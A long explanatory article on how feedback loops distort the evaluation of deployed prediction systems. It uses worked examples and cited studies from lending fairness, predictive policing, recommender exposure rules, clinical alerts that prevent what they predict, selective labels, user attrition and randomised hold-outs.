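In the policing study, patrols go each day to the 50 map cells where a model predicts the most crime. Officers discover 80 to 100% of incidents around those hotspots and 20 to 50% elsewhere, and the discovered incidents feed the next day's forecast. The discovery rate outside hotspots explained about 15 times as much variance as the rate inside them, partly because the study varied the outside rate over a wider range. In the regression, a 10-point rise in the outside rate narrows the gap by about 3.5 points, and a 10-point rise in the hotspot rate widens it by about 1.3.

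### What a smaller gap costs

Developers also care about profit or accuracy, so *FairSense* identifies the Pareto-optimal configurations, which cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on another. The trade-offs differed among the three systems. In lending, high profit did not evidently conflict with keeping the increase in the approval gap small, but it did conflict with keeping the increase in the credit score gap small. In opioid scoring, for any pair of measures, some configuration came close to the best on both.

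In policing, configurations with a more even spread of hotspots had fewer discovered incidents. A middle configuration made the spread much more even while losing few discoveries, but going further lost many discoveries for little added evenness. The study used the same model and number of hotspots throughout, so the configurations differ only in environmental parameters. They describe better and worse circumstances, which a police force cannot simply choose. It could still act on the result by moving some patrols outside the hotspots, as *FairSense* suggests.

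### When the fairer policy is also the more profitable one

On old data, a lender usually pays for fairness with lower profits. Valdrighi and colleagues show when this trade-off disappears after deployment. Their lender draws up a menu of policies by minimising

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

for different values of the fairness weight λ, from 0 to 1. On the old data, no policy on the menu beats another on both counts, because any gain in fairness comes with a higher loss. After deployment, each policy faces its own induced population. One policy then dominates another if it is at least as good on both loss and fairness and strictly better on one of them.

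Dominance comes from applicants near the lender's break-even point. Lending to them costs almost nothing on average, and those who repay return with higher scores and are more profitable. The lender turns away those who defaulted, because their scores have fallen, and loses nothing further on them. In the table below, a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 5, so the lender breaks even at an 83.3% chance of repayment. The chances of repaying again after a first repaid loan are invented. A refused applicant earns the lender nothing in either round.

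| Chance of repaying the first loan | Expected profit, first round | Chance of repaying again, after repaying once | Expected profit, second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83.3% | 0 | 90% | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| 80% | −0.20 | 88% | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| 75% | −0.50 | 86% | +0.12 | −0.38 |

Valdrighi and colleagues compare policies on the second round alone, in which lending to any of these three borrowers is profitable. Over both rounds, the lender loses money on the third borrower. So a dominant policy is better for the lender once the population has changed, but the first round may still be expensive.

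They tested the idea on the American credit scores that Liu and colleagues had used, with 500,000 simulated applicants. A default lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. A refusal, which had no effect on the score in their basic lending example, lowered it by 50. They used a Rawlsian definition of fairness, so they aimed to lower the refusal rate of the worse-off group. The most profitable policy on the old data had a cut-off score of about 655 for Black applicants.

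| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that a fairer policy dominates | Cut-off for Black applicants at the top of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

In all three cases, at least one fairer policy left the lender better off in the second round than ignoring fairness did, and the cut-off for white applicants did not have to change. The more a borrower gained by repaying, the further the lender could lower the cut-off for Black applicants.

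When fairness instead meant closing the gap, the lender did best by giving it no weight. The policies then raised the cut-off for white applicants as well, from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. White applicants made up 88% of the population, and the profit lost on them outweighed the gain on Black applicants.

In these experiments the applicants' benefit is a lower refusal rate, which doesn't guarantee higher credit scores. Under the gains and losses that Liu and colleagues assumed, borrowers with a 67% to 83% chance of repaying stand to gain from a loan that a lender looking only at old data would refuse them. Lending to borrowers with less than a 67% chance also lowers the refusal rate, but it reduces their scores on average.

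The lender's accuracy can also improve because its loans have harmed people. Valdrighi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which repayment added nothing to a borrower's credit score, default removed 150 points, and a wrong approval counted against the lender as much as a wrong refusal. As the fairness weight rose, the lender approved more Black applicants who were more likely to default than to repay, and their average chance of repayment fell. These policies never increased the lender's profits on the loans it made, but they did improve its accuracy, because fewer creditworthy people remained for it to refuse by mistake. An evaluator should therefore check what happened to applicants' chances of repayment before counting a fairer policy as a gain for everyone.

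### Choosing the state in which the loop settles

One round may be too short to show the long-run state of a feedback loop. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) first choose a fair long-run state, then search for a single fixed policy that leads to it from any starting population.

They model the population as a Markov chain, in which a person's chance of moving to each possible next score depends only on their current score and group. If people can eventually get from any score to any other, and do not cycle through scores on a fixed schedule, the population settles into the same distribution wherever it starts. For example, suppose that each year 20% of people with low scores rise to high scores and 10% of people with high scores fall back. The share with high scores settles at two thirds, because the number of people rising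 (20% of one third) then equals the number falling (10% of two thirds).

| Intervention | High scores at the start | After 5 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 57% | 67% |
| A one-off subsidy lifts some people to high scores | 50% | 64% | 67% |
| A new lending policy lets 30% rise each year | 10% | 70% | 75% |

The subsidy helps people sooner, but only the new policy changes the long-run outcome. Rateike and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of intervention, because a policy designed for the long run can be unfair before the system reaches that outcome. In one of their simulations, advising refused applicants on how to qualify next time changed the yearly rates and raised the approval rate among people likely to repay from about 81% to 94%.

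Their search can also fail to find a policy. If no single policy could keep the population in the fair state, then under the same assumptions no series of changing policies could either. The policymaker then has to pick another goal or change something besides the lending decisions, such as the cost of credit.

In a further test, Rateike and colleagues treated the dynamics as unknown. Using 5,278 COMPAS records, they simulated a history of decisions under a mediocre policy and estimated from it how people respond. They then designed a policy to keep the equal opportunity gap within 1 percentage point.

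| Basis for the policy | Utility in the long run | Equal opportunity gap in the long run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0.0489 | 0.9 |
| Dynamics estimated from the history | 0.0486 | 7.0 |
| Estimated dynamics, updated over 10 further steps | 0.0486 | 1.0 |

The policy based on estimates missed its target by a factor of seven, even though the model had the right form and only its parameter values were uncertain. Utility was almost the same in all three cases, so an operator watching only utility would have had no warning. Updating fixed the problem, but each update requires trying an imperfect policy on people and waiting for the results. The COMPAS data record reoffending over two years, so ten updates would take two decades.

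### Keeping a niche creator on a platform

The same kind of comparison works for recommendation platforms, where content creators can leave. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives an example with three creators and three groups of users, two with 100 users each and one with 10. Each user sees one creator, and the example specifies how much each group values each creator.

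| | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Group 2 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Group 3 (10 users) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A recommender that gives all users their favourite creator will show creator 1 to the two large groups and creator 2 to the small one, group 3. Every user's satisfaction is then 0.9, so no static test of user satisfaction would find a problem. But creators are likely to leave if they reach less than 10% of users, and creator 2 reaches only 4.8%. If creator 2 leaves, satisfaction in group 3 can be no higher than 0.2.

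The platform could guarantee every creator a minimum share of all users (De Pasquale and colleagues call this an exposure constraint) or an audience in proportion to how much users value that creator's work (an opportunity constraint). The next table shows how to get creator 2 to 10% with the least loss under each constraint.

| Rule | Users shown creators 1, 2 and 3 | Total immediate value |
|---|---|---|
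| No minimum | 200, 10, 0 | 189.0 |
| At least 10% of all users each | 168, 21, 21 | 164.6 |
| At least 36% of the audience that each creator's total value would justify | 188, 21, 0.4 | 183.1 |

The loss under the exposure rule is four times as large as under the opportunity rule because the exposure rule also makes the platform show 21 people creator 3's content, which they don't want. The exposure rule may still be better in some cases. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that creator 3 might be the only source of some viewpoint, and that a creator who gets an audience may improve.

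The platform can also meet its target over a period instead of in every recommendation list. If a creator should reach 700 users in a week, it should have reached 300 by the end of the third day. If it has reached only 240, the recommender adds a bonus to the creator's relevance scores in proportion to the missing 60, and the bonus shrinks as the creator catches up. A sports creator can then make up the shortfall at the weekend, when more sports fans visit, which reduces the relevance of other users' recommendations less than a daily quota would.

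### Learning from recorded outcomes

All the methods so far need a model of how people respond. Weber and colleagues avoid one in ELF, their algorithm for setting a threshold on a delayed outcome, by reweighting the records of the model already in use. Suppose that the old model approved applicants of a certain type 20% of the time and a new one would approve them 60% of the time. Each approved applicant in the records then counts three times (0.6 / 0.2), and each refused one counts half (0.4 / 0.8). If the approved ones later saved 10% of their income and the refused ones 5%, then 100 such records give

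(20 × 3 × 10 + 80 × 0.5 × 5) / 100 = 8%

The outcome is the average savings rate expected under the new model. The algorithm uses one part of the records to choose a candidate model and the rest to test it. It returns the candidate only if a confidence bound on the outcome clears the threshold.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in the American foster care system. The classifiers predicted who would find a full-time job, a prediction that might influence who gets financial help. The researchers generated the later outcomes artificially, mostly from the prediction plus some noise. A new classifier had to do at least as well as the old one for both Black and white youth, with at most a 10% chance of failing for either group.

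In 500 trials, ELF never returned a classifier that failed. Methods that enforce static fairness metrics always failed the requirement for Black youth. With little data, ELF was less accurate than the other methods (83% compared with over 90% at 1,000 records). It returned no classifier with fewer than 1,000 records, and returned one 91% of the time with 4,096.

The method cannot assess decisions that the old model never made for similar people, which is where lenders most need help. A lender with a strict cut-off of 655 has no record of loans to people below 655, so it cannot estimate the effects of a cut-off of 620 by reweighting its data. Weber and colleagues also assume that a decision has the same effect on a person whichever model is in use. This excludes responses to the policy as a whole, such as people no longer applying because the lender keeps refusing others like them.

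### Whether the assumptions decide the answer

*Simulating Eutopia* includes applicants who give up. Lenders trained for equal opportunity never lent to 15 to 26% of each group, and women gradually stopped applying. Lenders trained to equalise the groups' wealth lent to nearly everyone, and the best of them closed the wealth gap while keeping two thirds of the maximum profit. These results support judging lenders by outcomes less strongly than they appear to, because in this simulation a borrower who defaults loses no wealth, so a loan can never do harm. Rateike and colleagues likewise assume in their main experiments that a default leaves the credit score unchanged. If a default lowered the score by 150 points, as in the model of Liu and colleagues, lending to nearly everyone could leave many borrowers worse off.

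The result of a simulation can also depend on the local data and on how long the simulation runs. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* compares forecasting algorithms with hot spots policing, the older practice of patrolling wherever past records show the most crime. Over 300 simulated days in Baltimore, the algorithms were more accurate and, on average, fairer. Their bias also grew faster, so they might have become less fair than hot spots policing in a longer run. With crime records from 2018 and 2019, two of the methods sent more officers to white neighbourhoods, whereas an earlier simulation of Oakland had found that minority areas were over-policed.

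*FairSense* answers the objection by describing its method as a "what-if" analysis. The method is meant to find which design choices and unknowns matter most, so that developers can focus on those, rather than to forecast what will happen. The analyst only has to list a range of plausible values for each unknown. If the result hardly changes across that range, finding the true value isn't worth a costly study.

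Ranking parameters by their share of variance works well for those the analyst has listed with a wide enough range, but the share depends on that range. Suppose one decision rule widens a gap by 5 points more than another, and each 10-point increase in the penalty for default widens it by 1 point. If the analyst tries penalties of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the decision rule explains 83% of the variance. If the analyst tries 10, 60, 110 and 160, it explains only 17%, and the penalty explains the rest. The lending study in *FairSense* tried penalties from 16 to 40 points, far below the 150 that Liu and colleagues assumed. A ranking also omits any factor that nobody listed. The *FairSense* study had no parameter for people who stop applying, although they made a large difference to the results in *Simulating Eutopia*.

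Agreement with earlier work is also weak support. *FairSense* notes that its lending results match those of Liu and colleagues, but it took its data and much of its model from the same line of research. The match suggests that the simulation works as intended and does not show whether real borrowers behave as simulated.

An evaluator can avoid some of this difficulty by finding the value at which the ranking of two designs would flip. In the one-step lending model, if a borrower can expect to lose 15 points from a loan, approval is better than refusal only if refusal would harm the borrower more than losing 15 points. The evaluator needs to know only whether the harm is greater than that, not its exact size.

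### What calibration would require

To calibrate a simulation, an evaluator needs records of the same people over several decisions, including people the system refused. *Simulating Eutopia* points out that ordinary credit data come from a single acceptance rule and include no repeated interaction, so they cannot show how the population would respond to a different rule. Two simulations can fit such data equally well and still predict different results for a new policy. The problem is worst for a group that has stopped applying, because it no longer produces any data.

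The records also have to cover more than one policy, for example because the lender changed its cut-off or two branches used different ones. If they don't, the lender could approve some applicants at random near its cut-off, where it expects roughly to break even. This would show how loans affect people near the cut-off but not those far below it. Larger experiments soon become unacceptable, since measuring long-term harm to a group means using rules that the lender expects to fail. *Simulating Eutopia* considers this neither ethically defensible nor compatible with fair-lending regulation.

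To decide which loops to include, *FairSense* suggests drawing causal loop diagrams with people who know the setting. These diagrams show which quantities raise or lower which others, and economists and public health researchers already use them. Data alone will not reveal which loops to include. For example, a loan officer or debt adviser might point out that refused applicants turn to payday lenders, which no credit data set would show.

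The evaluator can then test how well the simulation predicts a period of the record that was not used to build it. A useful benchmark is a simple extension of the existing trend, because a simulation that predicts no better than this has added nothing about the loop. None of the studies above passed such a test on real people. *FairSense* reports no known suitable data for the systems it studied, and De Pasquale and colleagues say the scarcity of validated models is a major obstacle for recommendation platforms. Until such data exist, the evaluator has to do much of the calibration after launch, by comparing the simulation with the live system and correcting assumptions that prove wrong.

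## Measuring a running system that alters its own evidence

After launch, an evaluator can compare a simulation with records from the live system, but a system with a feedback loop affects what those records contain. A lender learns about repayment only from the people it approves. A hospital alert prompts treatment that may prevent the event it predicted. Police officers record more crime in the areas they patrol more. An evaluator can therefore apply the right formula to complete records and still get the wrong value, and more records of the same kind will not correct the error.

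### Refused applicants leave no repayment record

The equal opportunity gap compares approval rates among people who would repay, but a lender finds out who would repay only by approving them. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Suppose 500 applicants in each of two groups would repay, and the lender approves 400 of them in group A and 200 in group B. The true approval rates are 80% and 40%, a gap of 40 points. But the only repayers the lender knows about are the ones it approved, so both measured rates are 100% and the measured gap is zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the gap among approved applicants is zero whatever the lender does.

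One remedy is to use a model to predict which refused applicants would have repaid and add the predictions to the records. In group B, 300 refused applicants would have repaid. If the model predicts only 50, the group appears to have 250 people who would repay. The lender approved 200 of them, or 80%, the same as in group A, so the measured gap disappears again. A system trained to shrink the measured gap may therefore exploit prediction errors instead of treating people more equally.

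The same error can also create a gap that doesn't exist. For the difference between the groups' shares of people able to repay, the paper shows that

measured gap = true gap + (*r*ᴀ *e*ᴀ − *r*ʙ *e*ʙ)

where *r* is a group's refusal rate and *e* is the average prediction error among the people refused. If the lender refuses 750 people from group B and underestimates their average chance of repayment by a third (33 points), the measured gap is 25 points. The true gap is zero, because half of each group would repay.

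To learn about refused applicants, the lender has to approve some people it would otherwise turn down. The paper's method does this, and gives extra weight to repayment records from people who resemble refused applicants. In simulated lending with a threshold of 5 points, three fairness methods that used only approved applicants' records had average true gaps of 30 to 41 points, compared with 38 for a method that ignored fairness and 3 for the paper's method.

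The exploring lender's funds started at 1,000 and averaged 1,246 over the run, compared with about 1,625 for the lender that ignored fairness. Most of the shortfall probably came from closing the gap, because a fairness method with access to everyone's true ability to repay averaged only 1,157.

The guarantee requires that every kind of applicant the lender might refuse has had some chance of approval. A more cautious version broke this condition by never approving applicants to whom its policy gave less than a 25% chance. The gap still stayed at about 5 points, which suggests limited exploration can be enough, at least in that simulation.

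Exploration with real loans can also harm borrowers. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 1,000 refused applicants at random, and 40% of them would repay. The lender can then estimate the repayment rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender loses as much on the 50 loans as it would earn from 100 repaid loans. Under the credit score gains and losses that Liu and colleagues assumed, the 50 borrowers would lose an average of 60 points each.

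### Alerts that prevent what they predict

A hospital uses a model to warn staff about patients who are likely to deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the 80 deteriorations.

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 160 | 40 of 160 |
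| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 840 | 20 of 840 |
| Total deteriorations | 100 | 60 |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who deteriorate) | 50% | 25% |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged) | 80% | 67% |

The alert has spared 40 people, yet both measures of its accuracy have fallen. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models linked to the most successful treatments may look the least accurate after launch. Clinicians may then stop trusting them.

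Retraining on these records can make things worse. The new model would estimate the flagged patients' risk at 25%, when their risk without treatment is 50%. If the hospital's cut-off for an alert is 30%, the new model will stop flagging them and deteriorations will return to 100.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, give formulas for recovering the original accuracy. Let *C* be the change in the overall deterioration rate that the alerts cause. Here it is 6% − 10%, or −0.04. Then

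precision without treatment = measured precision − *C* ÷ share flagged = 0.25 + 0.04 ÷ 0.16 = 50%

sensitivity without treatment = 1 − (share of all patients who deteriorate unflagged) ÷ (deterioration rate − *C*) = 1 − 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 80%

*C* is hard to find because nobody observes the 10% rate once the alerts are running. Ansari and colleagues estimate *C* from the benefit of treatment and the number of patients treated before and after launch. In the example, nobody received the treatment before launch, and 16% of patients receive it afterwards. It lowers their risk by 25 percentage points on average, so *C* is −0.25 × 0.16 = −0.04.

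The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's benefit. An evaluator who wrongly thinks the treatment lowers risk by 35 points will put the model's precision at 60%. The evaluator cannot detect this mistake from the hospital's log, which would look the same if only 60 patients had been going to deteriorate, the model had flagged 40 of them and the treatment had done nothing.

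Ansari and colleagues tested their formulas by simulation. When the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and measured precision by about 65%, although the model had not changed. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values. But the method covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model influences staff only through its alerts. It also assumes that the evaluator has accounted for everything that affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates, which no data can confirm.

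Another option is to watch the total number of deteriorations. Ansari and colleagues point out that this total depends on more than the model's accuracy. It may stay flat because staff ignore good alerts or have no effective treatment, and it may fall because of the season. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If clinicians usually follow them and the model seems to be getting less accurate, successful treatment may be the cause.

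### Predictions that make themselves come true

A harmful system can look more accurate after launch. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital reserves the treatment for patients whom a model predicts will survive for six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients it helps most.

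The example below uses invented survival rates and 100 patients of each kind. Doctors often judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half.

| | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | Survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 100 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60% | 20% | 80 | 0.71 |

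Twenty more people die, and the AUC rises because the model had predicted their deaths. In the hospital alert example, the AUC falls from 0.86 to 0.77 while 40 people benefit. An evaluator who treated a falling AUC as a breach would therefore withdraw the helpful system and keep the harmful one.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

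| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

Few hospitals fit this setting exactly, but the table shows why an evaluator needs to record the treatment policy that the model replaced.

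Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, can also mislead. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after launch only if it has changed nobody's expected outcome. Such a model either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. In the hospital alert example, the whole benefit of the alert is that observed risk among flagged patients drops from 50% to 25%, but this drop also leaves the model miscalibrated.

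Calibration can also worsen for reasons other than successful treatment. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after launch, found that calibration worsened before AUC did. An evaluator who sees a loss of calibration therefore has to find out whether treatment caused it.

Retraining can entrench a self-fulfilling prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs are failing. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, but the hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone below 10%, so such patients die without it. A model retrained on their records predicts a 0% chance. Even if ECMO improves, the hospital has no data to show that these patients could now survive.

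A prediction can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* discusses cases in which the predicted outcome would have happened anyway, but acting on the prediction changed how it came about. If doctors stop treating a patient because they predict death, the death provides no evidence about what treatment would have done, even if the patient would have died with treatment too.

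### How many deaths were foregone conclusions

After cardiac arrest, doctors often withdraw life support from comatose patients who seem unlikely to recover, and the deaths then appear to confirm the prognosis. These deaths also bias any model trained on the records.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. For 1,431 patients, the result of full treatment was unknown. Most of these patients died after doctors withdrew life support, and the rest died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, possibly after less intensive care. Thirty-eight experts reviewed these cases in groups of three or four and estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if life support had continued.

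| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it was this high | All experts thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 patients (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The 63.8% figure depends on a low threshold and on the most optimistic expert in each group. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in a field where the same self-fulfilling prophecy may have shaped the evidence. Even so, the results make it hard to justify counting every such death as a correct prediction.

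Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, tried to reduce the bias by excluding patients whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. That left 101 patients at eight German hospitals, all still comatose three days after their cardiac arrest. After a year, 33 had a good outcome, and none of those 33 had had two or more unfavourable test results within 14 days.

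This is reassuring about the tests, but with only 33 good outcomes, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 9%. Staff and families also knew the results, which may have affected later care. Goetze and colleagues found that the patients they had excluded had test results at least as bad as those of included patients who did poorly. They conclude that a self-fulfilling prophecy is unlikely to be the main explanation, although they cannot rule it out.

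### Police find crime where they look

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models patrols with an urn of coloured balls. A single officer covers two areas, A and B. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B.

1. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, they add one ball of that colour.
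3. The next morning they draw from the updated urn.

Suppose a patrol is equally likely to find crime in either area. The right split is half and half, but the urn does not tend towards it. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, from nearly all patrols in A to nearly all in B. In general, the starting balls and chance in the early draws determine the result, so old records can bias patrols permanently.

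Even a slight difference in crime between the areas causes a runaway feedback loop. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding crime in A and an 11% chance in B, an ideal split, proportional to those chances, would send 52% of patrols to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share approaches 100%, because the extra patrols in B find extra crime, which leads the system to send even more patrols there.

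The proof concerns the long-run limit, which areas this similar approach very slowly. Ignoring random variation, an urn that starts with equal numbers of each color would send 90% of patrols to B only after the number of black balls had grown by a factor of about 31 billion. With chances of 10% and 20%, a factor of 81 is enough. An evaluator of a real system with similar areas is therefore more likely to see a split of patrols that reflects old records than a complete runaway.

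When the areas differ more and old records expire, the runaway can happen within a few years. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland. They set the starting numbers of balls to the districts' past incident counts, 609 and 379, and used estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The first district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving almost all of them.

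The correction removes the effect of patrol numbers from the records. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball's colour differs from the first. In an area that gets 90% of the patrols, 90% of the crime discovered therefore goes unrecorded.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Chance of finding crime on a patrol | 10% | 11% |
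| Crimes found | 90 | 11 |
| Share of crimes kept | 10% | 90% |
| Crimes recorded | 9 | 9.9 |

The uncorrected records make A look eight times as bad as B. The corrected records give the true ratio of 10 to 11, but the correction discards more than four fifths of the data. Ensign and colleagues note that the police could instead keep every discovery and divide each area's total by its share of patrols, which gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 for A and 11 ÷ 0.1 = 110 for B. Neither method works for an area that no officer visits.

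The correction only filters the forecasting software's inputs, so it needs no access to the software itself. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol, a commercial patrol-planning program, in 300 simulated year-long runs. The correction kept the split around the correct value, though still noisy, whereas the split varied wildly between runs without it.

Crimes that residents report are a partly independent source of data, because they don't depend on where officers go. They weaken the loop but don't remove it. If reports and discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper sends about 60% of patrols to the first Oakland district instead of 56.7%. The full correction therefore filters the discoveries and changes how much the reports count. Reports share the weight with discoveries in the area that the officer visits, but count in full in the other area, which has no discoveries that day.

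This correction relies on residents reporting crime at the true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they do not. If people in one area rarely call the police, the correction cannot supply the missing reports. Surveys that ask residents about crimes they have experienced could provide a separate check, but they are too slow and coarse for planning daily patrols.

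### People who leave drop out of the averages

A metric can also improve because the users a system serves worst have left. Suppose a speech recogniser has 1,000 users in each of two groups, with an error rate of 10% for group A and 30% for group B. Each month, 10% of A and 30% of B stop using it. After five months, 590 people remain in A and 168 in B, and the average error rate has fallen from 20% to 14%, although the rate within each group has not changed.

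*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) adds retraining to this loop. In its simulation, two groups start at the same size and a classifier serves both about equally well. Users leave in proportion to its errors, and each new version trains on whoever remains. Small chance differences leave one group with slightly fewer users, so the next version favours the other group, and more of the smaller group's users leave. After 500 rounds, one group supplies almost none of the data and gets poor results.

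Hashimoto and colleagues also measured how real users respond. They built ten versions of a text autocomplete system from tweets in African-American and Standard American English, then asked 1,000 online workers to try them and say whether they would keep using them. They used the answers to simulate the feedback loop. A training method that puts more weight on the worst-served examples raised retention among users of the African-American English tweets from 0.70 to 0.85, with only a slight loss for the others. The method works without data on who belongs to which group. They advise against using it for loans or criminal justice, because the people it protects may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

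*Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates loan applicants who leave after two unjust refusals in a row, or if they are refused while their own group is doing worse than the other among people they know. Applicants whom the lender correctly refuses also leave. With no fairness rule, only 15% of applicants remained at the fifth step. Measured unfairness was lower than if everyone had stayed, because the people with the most reason to complain had left.

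Even a metric designed to detect departures can mislead. The difference between the two groups' retention rates shrank from 26.6 points at the second step to 14.0 at the fifth, even though the disadvantaged group went from being about two thirds as likely to remain as the other group to about one third as likely. Since the groups began at about the same size, those figures mean that roughly 57% of the disadvantaged group and 84% of the other remained at the second step, and roughly 8% and 22% at the fifth.

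An evaluator can follow everyone who was present at launch and keep them in the denominator after they leave. If 80 of the 100 remaining applicants get a loan but 900 others have stopped applying, the approval rate is 80% among those who still apply and 8% among the original group. Following people who leave requires their consent and a way to contact them, and the evaluator has to find out whether they left because of the system or because they no longer needed a loan.

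### The price of a random hold-out

The most direct way to learn what would happen without a system is to switch it off for some people at random. In the hospital example, the model could score every patient but hide its alerts for a few chosen at random. The flagged patients in this group would deteriorate at their natural rate of 50%, so the hospital could measure the model's accuracy without any correction.

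If the hospital holds out 100 patients, it can expect the model to flag only 16 of them, and the standard error of the measured precision is 12.5 points. To reduce that error to 5 points, it needs about 100 flagged patients, or 625 held out in all. Fifty of the flagged patients would deteriorate, and alerts would have prevented 25 of those deteriorations. The hospital can spread the hold-out over a month or a year, but each estimate with a 5-point standard error would still lead to about 25 avoidable deteriorations.

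Ansari and colleagues consider such hold-outs ethically troubling once staff rely on the alerts in normal care. The case for them is stronger before launch, when nobody knows whether the alerts help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial at that stage, in which some care-givers get access to the model and others don't, and the evaluator compares their patients' outcomes. This measures the benefit to patients directly, so it would expose a self-fulfilling prophecy. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that a trial can take years, and that patients and treatments may change enough in that time to make the model outdated.

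Sometimes the data an evaluator needs already exist. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) points out that trials of a treatment include a control group that did not receive it. Pooling the control and treated groups without adjustment would bias the result, so the paper reweights the data to use both. In its experiments, this led to better choices between models than using the control group alone. The paper also considers temporarily pausing a treatment, but this is difficult when a hospital has a permanent team for it, as is often the case with well-established treatments.

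An organisation that cannot randomise often compares results before and after launch, but an existing trend can make this comparison misleading, as *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) explains. Suppose a hospital had 130, 120, 110 and 100 deteriorations in the four quarters before it launched its alerts and 95 in the quarter after. The earlier trend would have brought the number down to 90, so the alerts may have done harm. Comparing results with an extension of the earlier trend is called interrupted time series analysis. It is cheap, but it cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of anything else that changed in the same quarter, such as a new drug.

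Using data from outside the system avoids the need to withhold anything. A lender could check with a credit bureau whether the applicants it refused repaid loans from other lenders. The check would cover only applicants who found another lender, and they may have borrowed on different terms.

### Choosing what a monitor checks

A hold-out gives one estimate, but a hospital also needs to know promptly when a model gets worse. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compare ways to detect this for a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned hospital readmission within 30 days. Clinicians see the prediction and decide whether to book a follow-up appointment, which may prevent the readmission.

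The hospital can check each of three criteria either by randomising follow-up appointments or by using ordinary records. All three compare predictions with what happens under a particular treatment, so the model is not penalised when an appointment works. Positive predictive value is the share of "high-risk" predictions that turn out to be right, and negative predictive value is the same share for "low-risk" predictions.

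| What the monitor checks | Easy to interpret? | Assumption if randomised | Assumptions with ordinary records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above their thresholds | Yes | Every patient could receive either treatment | The same, and the records contain everything that affects both treatment and outcome |
| Predictive values stay above their thresholds in each chosen subgroup | Yes | As above | As above |
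| Predicted risks are not too extreme for any subgroup | Less so | None | The records contain everything that affects both treatment and outcome |

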